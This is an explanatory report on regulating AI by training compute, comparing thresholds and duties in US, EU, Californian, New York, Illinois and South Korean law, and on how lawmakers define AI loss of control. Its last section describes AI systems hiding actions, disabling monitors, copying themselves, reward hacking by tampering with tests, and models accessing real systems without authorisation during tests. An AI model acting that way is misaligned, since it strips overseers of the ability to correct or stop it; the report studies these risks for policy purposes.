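# Regulating the computing power used to train advanced AI, and laws against AI systems that are hard to control

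## What training compute is and why governments regulate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the most capable models take more than 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros. Governments began using training compute as a regulatory threshold in October 2023, when a United States executive order introduced reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union, California and New York have since written their own compute thresholds into law.

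A compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin) is attractive largely because it can apply to a planned model as well as a finished one. Lawmakers mostly want to regulate frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their day, because new and dangerous abilities are likely to appear there first. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, but a company knows before training starts roughly how much computation it has budgeted.

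### Training, chips and clusters

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of very long lists of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for turning an input into an output. Training is the search for useful values of those numbers. For a language model, a program feeds in a stretch of text and the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program measures the prediction's error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples and on tasks with graded answers. The result is a file that the company can copy and run for customers. Running it also takes chips, but a single answer takes a minute fraction of the computation used in training.

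Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so a chip that does thousands of multiplications at once is much faster than an ordinary processor. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the start of the present era to 2010–2012, when researchers first trained neural networks on graphics chips built for video games. Chip makers now design versions specifically for AI. Even so, one chip is far too slow. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of that peak would need some 2,850 years to train a large model of 2024.

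Developers therefore connect tens of thousands of chips into a training cluster, using fast networking so that they can all work on one model together. The chips have to exchange their adjustments to the weights continually, and they sit idle if the links are slow. So networking speed is part of what defines a training cluster, and it appears in the legal definitions below.

Models have tended to improve predictably as training compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that each tenfold increase in compute lowered a language model's prediction error by about 11 per cent, provided that the model and its data grew along with the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers get the best model for a given amount of compute by enlarging the model and its data in equal proportion. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. They gave companies a reason to spend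 more on training, since the return on a larger run was partly predictable, and they gave regulators a reason to think that the largest runs would produce the most capable models. But scaling laws don't show which particular skills a model will have, and the compute needed for a given skill has been falling as methods improve, which a later section discusses.

### A quantity and a speed

FLOP measures the total number of operations in a training run, while FLOP/s measures how many operations a chip or cluster can perform each second. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. Much of the confusion between them comes from the abbreviation "FLOPS", which some writers use for the total and others for the speed. A law that regulates models needs to use FLOP, and a law that regulates clusters needs to use FLOP/s.

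For the quantity there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. N includes only active parameters because some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and the rest require no arithmetic.

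Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had almost these dimensions, and Meta put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25. The formula works well for the long first phase of training on text. It needs additions for later phases, especially those in which the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their grades, because generating the attempts also takes computation.

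The other way to calculate training compute is to multiply the cluster's peak speed by the share of that peak it achieves and by the running time. A cluster of about 100,000 H100-type chips has a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. Chips wait for data and for one another, and some break down, so the cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that speed, it reaches 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds (about 3 days) and 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds (about 29 days). Training the model in the example above would take a little over 10 days.

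A cluster one tenth the size could also reach 10^26 operations, but it would take more than nine months. Regulators therefore have some reason to track both cluster size and the total compute used to train a model. A list of the biggest clusters shows who could cross a given threshold within weeks, while a duty on models also covers developers who train for longer on smaller clusters or rent computing power.

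### Why computation offers a handle

Governments used computing hardware as a policy tool well before they regulated AI models by the amount of compute used to train them. They subsidised chip factories, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues set out the general case for governing AI through compute. The paper had 19 authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and it supplied much of the vocabulary that later proposals use. It divides AI's technical inputs into data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms, like the trained model itself, are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties follow from this or accompany it.

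Large-scale compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, the cluster in the example would draw around 140 megawatts. A company cannot easily hide such a site from its electricity supplier.

Computing power is also excludable, meaning that suppliers can deny people access to it. A seller can decline to ship a chip, and a cloud company can close an account. In contrast, no one can take back an algorithm after it has been published, or a model after its weights have been put online.

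Third, compute is quantifiable. Operations are interchangeable, so a developer can add them up, whereas two datasets of equal size may differ enormously in value. The paper also says that others can easily verify the count, which is the weakest part of the list. A developer can measure its own training run, but an outsider who sees only the building can learn its maximum computing speed, not what the chips have been computing. A later section explains how a regulator could check.

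Lastly, the supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated. A few companies dominate chip design and fabrication, and only ASML, a Dutch company, has commercially sold the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Production is also slow to expand. A government that wants to track or influence where advanced chips go can start with a short list of firms. This mainly helps the few governments with authority over those firms.

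These properties support three uses. Visibility means knowing who is building what. Developers and cloud companies might report large training runs, or an international registry might record the owner of each advanced chip. Allocation means changing who gets compute and for what purpose, for example by subsidising beneficial research, pooling resources in a joint international project, or changing the overall pace of AI progress. Enforcement means using hardware to ensure that rules are followed. The paper's examples include physical limits on the networking between chips, so that nobody can assemble a cluster above a certain size, and controls that block a risky training run unless several parties consent.

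The paper recommends none of these outright, and its authors say they disagree widely about which, if any, would be desirable. It also warns of intrusion on privacy, leaks of commercial secrets, a concentration of power in whoever controls the chips, and small specialised models that are dangerous despite using very little compute. Two of its proposed guardrails matter for the borderline case at the end of this section. The first would exclude small-scale computing and non-AI computing from compute governance, and the second would apply controls in advance only to risks that justify it.

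### The first American rules

The United States had begun working on visibility before that paper appeared. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose two reporting duties within 90 days (Federal Register, 2023).

One of the order's duties applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and suit a wide range of uses. They also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading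 human control through deception or obfuscation. A model still met the definition if the released product had safeguards.

A developer had to tell the government about its current and planned training activities, how it protected them from attack, and who owned and held the model's weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, including any results on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself.

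The definition was hard to apply because it depended on a model's abilities. Developers have to test a model to find out whether it can help build a weapon, and even testing may not reveal this. So until the Secretary wrote better technical conditions, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold is lower because of a worry that narrow models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The example cluster would pass 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes.

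The other duty, based on computing speed, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively" connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of links runs between them, even without a direct cable. The speed threshold equals the peak speed in the worked example, so a cluster just large enough to report would need about a month to train a model large enough to report.

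The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule in September. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) kept the main numbers but changed much of the detail.

| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Proposed rule (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
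| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | A single data centre | No condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months |

Several of these changes closed gaps. Removing the single-site condition meant that a company could not escape the rule by spreading one cluster over two buildings. The phrase "without sparsity" excluded the doubled speed that makers quote for some chips when they can skip over zeros in a table of numbers. The rule also said that one multiplication with its addition counts as two operations. A developer who counted them as one would halve its total, and a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations would drop below the threshold. However, neither text stated the numerical precision of the operations. Many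 AI chips run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so the same cluster could fall on either side of the 10^20 threshold.

A company that had a qualifying training run or cluster, or planned one within six months, would notify the Department by email on a fixed quarterly date, then answer its questions within 30 days. Including plans was important because a month-long training run could otherwise begin and end between two notices. The Department would treat the answers as confidential. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. It noted that 10^26 was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models in use at the time, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

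Neither the order nor the proposed rule required anyone to seek permission. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President obtain information from companies to assess the industrial base for national defence. The Department therefore justified its questions by arguing that the military would come to depend on such models, and that the government had to know whether they were reliable, secure and available. That argument could support a duty to report, but it would have been a much weaker basis for ordering a company to stop.

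The rule was still a proposal in the November 2024 copy that AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, used for its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new administration, which also ended the instruction behind the rule. The 10^26 figure remained in use because state lawmakers had begun to borrow it.

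### Data-centre moratoria: a borderline case

The most forceful American restrictions on computing in 2026 targeted the construction of data centres and did not mention training. In July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a pause on state permits for large new data centres, the first statewide measure of its kind. She cited utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for residents, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Maine's legislature had passed a similar measure earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Towns and counties were acting faster than states, and by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

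Voters appear to support local limits on data centres. According to a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, voters chose tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by 4 November 2026 (cited in Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium a week after the midterm elections, although no company had applied to build a very large data centre there. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027. Cities cite concerns about electricity, water, noise, emissions and land, and Memphis also cites traffic, lighting and vibration.

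These measures are arguably compute governance, because they restrict the physical resource that Sastry and colleagues describe, and they can do so because it is detectable and excludable. New York's order covers sites of 50 megawatts or more. On the same assumption of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 50-megawatt site could hold about 35,000 H100s and reach 10^26 FLOP in under three months, so the order covers buildings where a company could train a frontier model. If enough states followed, computing capacity would grow more slowly, and the paper lists changing the pace of AI progress as one use of allocation. Opponents of the moratoria make a similar point when they warn that the pauses cede ground to China.

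The details of the New York order, however, suggest that it isn't aimed at advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the order's definition covers any facility that stores, processes or distributes data. A site that hosts bank records or streams films therefore counts just as much as one that trains models, which is what the first of the two guardrails warns against. The order also exempts facilities used mainly for research or education, including Empire AI, which it names and which is a state-backed consortium that runs AI computers for universities.

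The pause on state permits ends when an agency completes a study of energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Press reports described a pause of up to a year, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for the study. The study's topics do not include what the computers are used for. A developer that used clean power, limited noise and paid the host town generously could satisfy every concern behind the order and then train any model it liked. The legislature's own bill is stricter, with thresholds that start at 1 megawatt, but according to DLA Piper its additional duties concern renewable energy, labour standards, public hearings and benefits for host communities. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports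 that a state bill with stringent rules for data centres was still on its way to the governor in early December.

A moratorium on new data centres passed over energy prices affects the supply of compute, but it does not use compute to govern AI. A rule is better classified by what it requires companies to do than by motive alone, since legislators vote for the same text for different reasons. If affecting supply were enough, electricity tariffs and zoning codes would also count as compute governance, and the term would be too broad to be useful. The effects on supply are also uncertain, because a developer that cannot build in Boise can build elsewhere, and New York was not a destination for the biggest data centres even before a moratorium.

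A federal bill with a very similar name gets a different result under this test. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres across the country until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would also use the excludability of computing hardware abroad, by banning exports of hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. The conditions for ending the moratorium also include local concerns, covering electricity bills,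 union jobs and the climate, but clean power alone would not be enough to end it.

The prohibition is blunt, because it would apply equally to a site that trains a frontier model and one that only answers customers' questions with a model trained years before. A site counts as an AI data centre if it is used for AI "at scale", or if it has a capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or very high power per server rack. The definition contains no figure in FLOP or FLOP/s.

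## What compute thresholds do in the laws now in force

By December 2026, five jurisdictions had enacted laws that use a compute threshold to determine which AI models to regulate. The laws of the European Union, California and South Korea already apply, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the other four. A developer that crosses the threshold must assess risks, document how it addresses them and report to a public body. None of the five laws bans a model for exceeding the threshold.

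### The threshold as a filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls such a threshold an "initial filter". Regulators can't examine every model, so they need an easy test that picks out the few worth examining. Many countries similarly require audits of companies above a certain size, without treating size as evidence of fraud.

A capability threshold is a measured ability of a model that triggers duties or stops further work, such as the ability to give an untrained person real help with a biological weapon. A risk threshold is based on an estimate of how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. A very capable model may still pose little risk if its developer guards the weights well and lets few people use it.

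A model's capabilities and risks are closer than its training compute to what lawmakers worry about, but they are much harder to measure, especially before the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using training compute to identify which models to test against capability thresholds. The test results would then help determine which safeguards each model needs. As a precaution, a law could also require some safeguards based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

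On this account, the filter lets regulators see potentially risky models early and makes companies spend enough on understanding them. It also tends to spare small firms, which usually can't afford very large training runs, while developers that can afford them can probably afford compliance too. The filter will catch some harmless models, especially if the threshold is low, and miss some dangerous ones, especially if it is high, so it matters whether a law has a way to correct these mistakes.

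The EU and the three American states count the computation used in pre-training, the long first phase, and in later training. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would mean constant re-measurement. Including later training looks better now than it did in 2024, since developers have put far more computation into reinforcement learning, which trains a model on graded tasks.

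### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough indicator that a model is general-purpose. The higher threshold helps identify general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are subject to heavier duties.

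Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. This threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, according to the Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Because of the presumption, the Commission need not show that a model above the threshold has any particular capability, and a provider that disagrees has the burden of proof.

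The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The second trigger matters because a large cluster can reach 10^25 operations within days. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) under which providers should know before training ends that they will exceed the threshold, since large runs take a lot of planning. So the notice can be due before training finishes, and perhaps before it starts.

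When a provider notifies the Commission, it can contest the classification by showing that the model does not present a systemic risk despite the compute used, and under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines this argument should rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties stay. The Commission may also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors including how many people and businesses use the model.

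Providers of models in the systemic-risk class must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. The Act does not list which abilities are too dangerous, so much of the detail comes from a code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance.

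Training compute under the Act includes all computation used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company adapting Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (3.8 × 10^25 operations) could therefore use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations without taking on a provider's duties, and very few companies would come near that limit.

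Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Commission adopts and the European Parliament or the Council can block. The text in force on 27 July 2026 still set the compute threshold at 10^25.

Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers of these models began a year later. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also request information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Providers of models that were already on the EU market before August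 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so as of December 2026 the Commission can't yet enforce the duties for those models.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. This transparency law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to get permission to proceed. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute.

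Most of the duties also depend on revenue. They apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This test spares firms that could not easily handle the heavier paperwork. But a well-funded start-up with nothing yet to sell could train one of the largest models in the world and would only have to publish a short report of basic facts at release, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses, report incidents, make honest statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. It could not be fined under the act even for failing to report, because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

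A large developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about them, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

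The company must then comply with its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives SB 53, a transparency law, some force even though it sets no safety standard. The law follows the order that Heim and Koessler propose, with compute thresholds first and capability thresholds second, except that the company sets the capability thresholds. A developer that wrote vague thresholds would therefore be less likely to violate them.

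By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

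SB 53 has no procedure like the EU's for adding a capable model below the threshold or exempting a harmless one above it. It also doesn't require companies to disclose training compute, so in practice each company works out for itself whether the law applies. To keep the act's definitions current, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. The Legislature would still have to vote to change the threshold.

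### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text of those amendments, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

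The New York and California laws differ mainly in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports. The Department can also make rules, so New York can add detail without new legislation.

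The amended act also has a provision that resembles a licensing requirement. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people. The required items don't include information about the model, its training or its safety, although the office may ask for more. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with revenues above $500 million.

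Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws share "the same core regulatory template". Illinois has the same compute and revenue tests, and the same maximum penalties as New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that Illinois is the only state to require an independent audit each year.

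The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, would bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bar any fee that depends on the audit's result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, though the developer could insist that the auditor read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor would report on whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

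The auditor checks compliance, much of it with rules that the company wrote. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could therefore get a clean report. The audit still closes a gap, because in California and New York the state may learn of a broken promise only if an employee speaks up or something goes wrong. New York at first passed a similar requirement, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes its removal to months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence.

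In Illinois, the disclosure filing and whistleblower protections apply from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties apply from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act kept the audit date and the penalties.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The act supports the AI industry and imposes several sets of duties, most of which do not depend on training compute. The safety duties for "high-performance AI" start at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute. Other provisions cover AI that labels itself as AI or affects people's rights in sensitive fields.

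ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a model must meet the compute threshold and all the other criteria, one of which is that it represents state-of-the-art technology. A draft government notice added criteria based on risk, according to the law firm Baker Botts. These extra criteria can only narrow the group of models that the compute threshold selects, whereas the European Commission can also bring in a dangerous model trained with less compute.

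According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an operator of high-performance AI may have to carry out a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life cycle, and report on them. The sanctions are light. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

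Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials described these as the first legal safety obligations for frontier AI anywhere. That claim is hard to accept, since the EU's duties had applied for more than five months by then and California's for three weeks.

### The five laws side by side

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | South Korea AI Basic Act |
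|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | At least 10^26 |
| What counts | All training before release, including synthetic data | Original run and later training | Original run and later training | Original run and later training | Cumulative training compute |
| Extra tests | None, but the Commission can add or release models | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | State-of-the-art technology; risk criteria |
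| Main duties | Notify, evaluate, mitigate, secure, report incidents | Publish and follow a framework; report on releases and incidents | As California, plus a disclosure filing | As New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Manage risk over the life cycle and report on it |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 30 million won |
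| Start date | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | 22 January 2026; grace period for fines |

Few of these duties require a company to do anything before it trains a model. New York and Illinois will require the disclosure filing before training. The EU's notice may also be due before training, depending on when the provider knows how much compute it will use. In California, a large developer needs a framework once it has begun a qualifying run, but the decisions it must cover are whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

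By the time of release, an EU provider should also have evaluated the model and dealt with the systemic risks it found. Under the American state laws, a large developer must publish its risk summaries by the day of release. Such a developer could in principle publish an alarming summary and release the model the same day. It would break the law only if the release breached its own framework or if its statements were false or misleading.

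The EU requires a report of a serious incident without undue delay, and the states set the deadlines described above. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn is the strongest remedy in any of the five laws, but it applies only to a model that already exists. None of the laws requires a developer to get approval for a training run, and a developer that has made the required filings can begin without waiting for a reply.

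### How many models cross the thresholds

Public estimates of how many models these laws cover come mainly from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the computation used in AI. By June 2025 it had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and it could not rule out that another 22 had reached that level.

Epoch searched recent releases from the large laboratories, the leading entries on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and the most-downloaded open models. Where a developer had published the number of parameters and the amount of data, or the chips and the training time, Epoch calculated the training compute from those. Many developers publish neither, so for some of their language models Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores, using the relation between score and compute in models whose compute it knew. When Epoch tested this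 method on known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The true figure for Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch estimates at 1.6 × 10^25, could therefore be below the EU threshold.

The models on the list come from a dozen developers in the United States, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia. The Commission had written a few months earlier that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. Nearly all the listed models were public before August 2025, and those on the EU market by then have the extra time to comply.

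Only two of the 33 models had estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 with fairly high confidence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure it labels speculative. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch still listed the training run for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26. Models became much more capable in the year after Grok 4's release, so it is more likely that companies kept larger training runs secret than that training runs stopped growing.

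When South Korea's law took effect, the government believed that no existing model met the law's bar, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, a repost of a news report. Yet Epoch estimates that Grok-3's training compute was more than four times the threshold. The law's additional criteria may explain the difference, or officials may have lacked figures that developers do not publish.

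There is only a projection for the current number of models above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combined trends in spending, chip performance and the spread of compute among developers, and projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027. Its more cautious scenario gave about 10 and its more aggressive one about 80. The median projection for 2030 is over 200. The projection counts each large training run once, however many versions a company makes from it, and leaves out models that are neither influential nor advanced enough to enter Epoch's database. A regulator that treated each version as a separate model would have more models to review than these figures suggest.

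## What lawmakers mean by an AI system that is hard to control

Regulators use compute thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny, and one danger they then look for is a system that people cannot control. Lawmakers have described this danger in several ways since 2023, and a single phrase can determine whether a company must report an incident or whether a government has the power to stop a system.

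### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intent and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The definition concerns behaviour and does not assume the system is conscious. A system has a goal, in this behavioural sense, if it keeps choosing actions that lead towards some outcome and tries another route when one fails.

An AI system that is hard to control becomes a matter for legislation when it meets three conditions at once. It pursues something its developer did not intend. It resists or escapes correction, for instance by hiding what it does, disabling a monitor or copying itself to a computer the developer does not run. It is also capable enough for this to matter, for example because it can break into computer networks.

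Several more familiar problems have some of these elements but not all of them. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful goal. If a criminal gets a chatbot to write malicious software, the company can close the account. An ordinary malfunction is unintended, but people can correct it. A booking program that misreads a date will buy the wrong ticket, but it will stop when its owner tells it to. Autonomy only means that a system acts without step-by-step supervision. An AI agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions, could run a warehouse all night exactly as its owner wishes. A system that nobody can switch off is not necessarily hard to control in this sense either. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, but each copy may still do what the person running it wants.

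Real cases can be harder to sort. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had accessed real systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic found two recurring faults. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The first fault looks like a malfunction, while the second is closer to an unintended goal, though it does not by itself involve resisting correction.

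The word "intended" is also hard to apply. A developer that trains a model to pass software tests wants working software. If the model instead passes by tampering with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking, it uses means the developer would have forbidden. Whether it pursued an unintended goal depends on whether the assigned goal is described as passing the tests or as writing software that works.

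### Five legal wordings

The 2023 executive order treated evading human control as an ability, so it could cover a model that was good at this even if the model had never done it and had no tendency to.

California's SB 53 deals with control mostly through its list of critical safety incidents. One is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The act does not define "loss of control", and the clause applies only after someone has been hurt or killed. A model could run for a month on servers its developer knew nothing about without triggering the clause if nobody was hurt. Another clause, which can apply sooner, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

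The EU's code of practice names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that providers must always assess. It defines the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible sources include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking. Providers must consider this risk before anything has gone wrong.

Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed the broadest wording in June 2026, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain risks, or coordinate a delay in training or release to reduce them. One such risk is that an AI system will substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain, disable or terminate it. The broad definition burdens companies little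 because it lets them cooperate without requiring them to do anything. Breadth would matter more in a law that lets the government shut down a product.

| Text | What it describes | Must the goal be unintended? | Must the system resist or escape control? | Harm or danger required | Treatment of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
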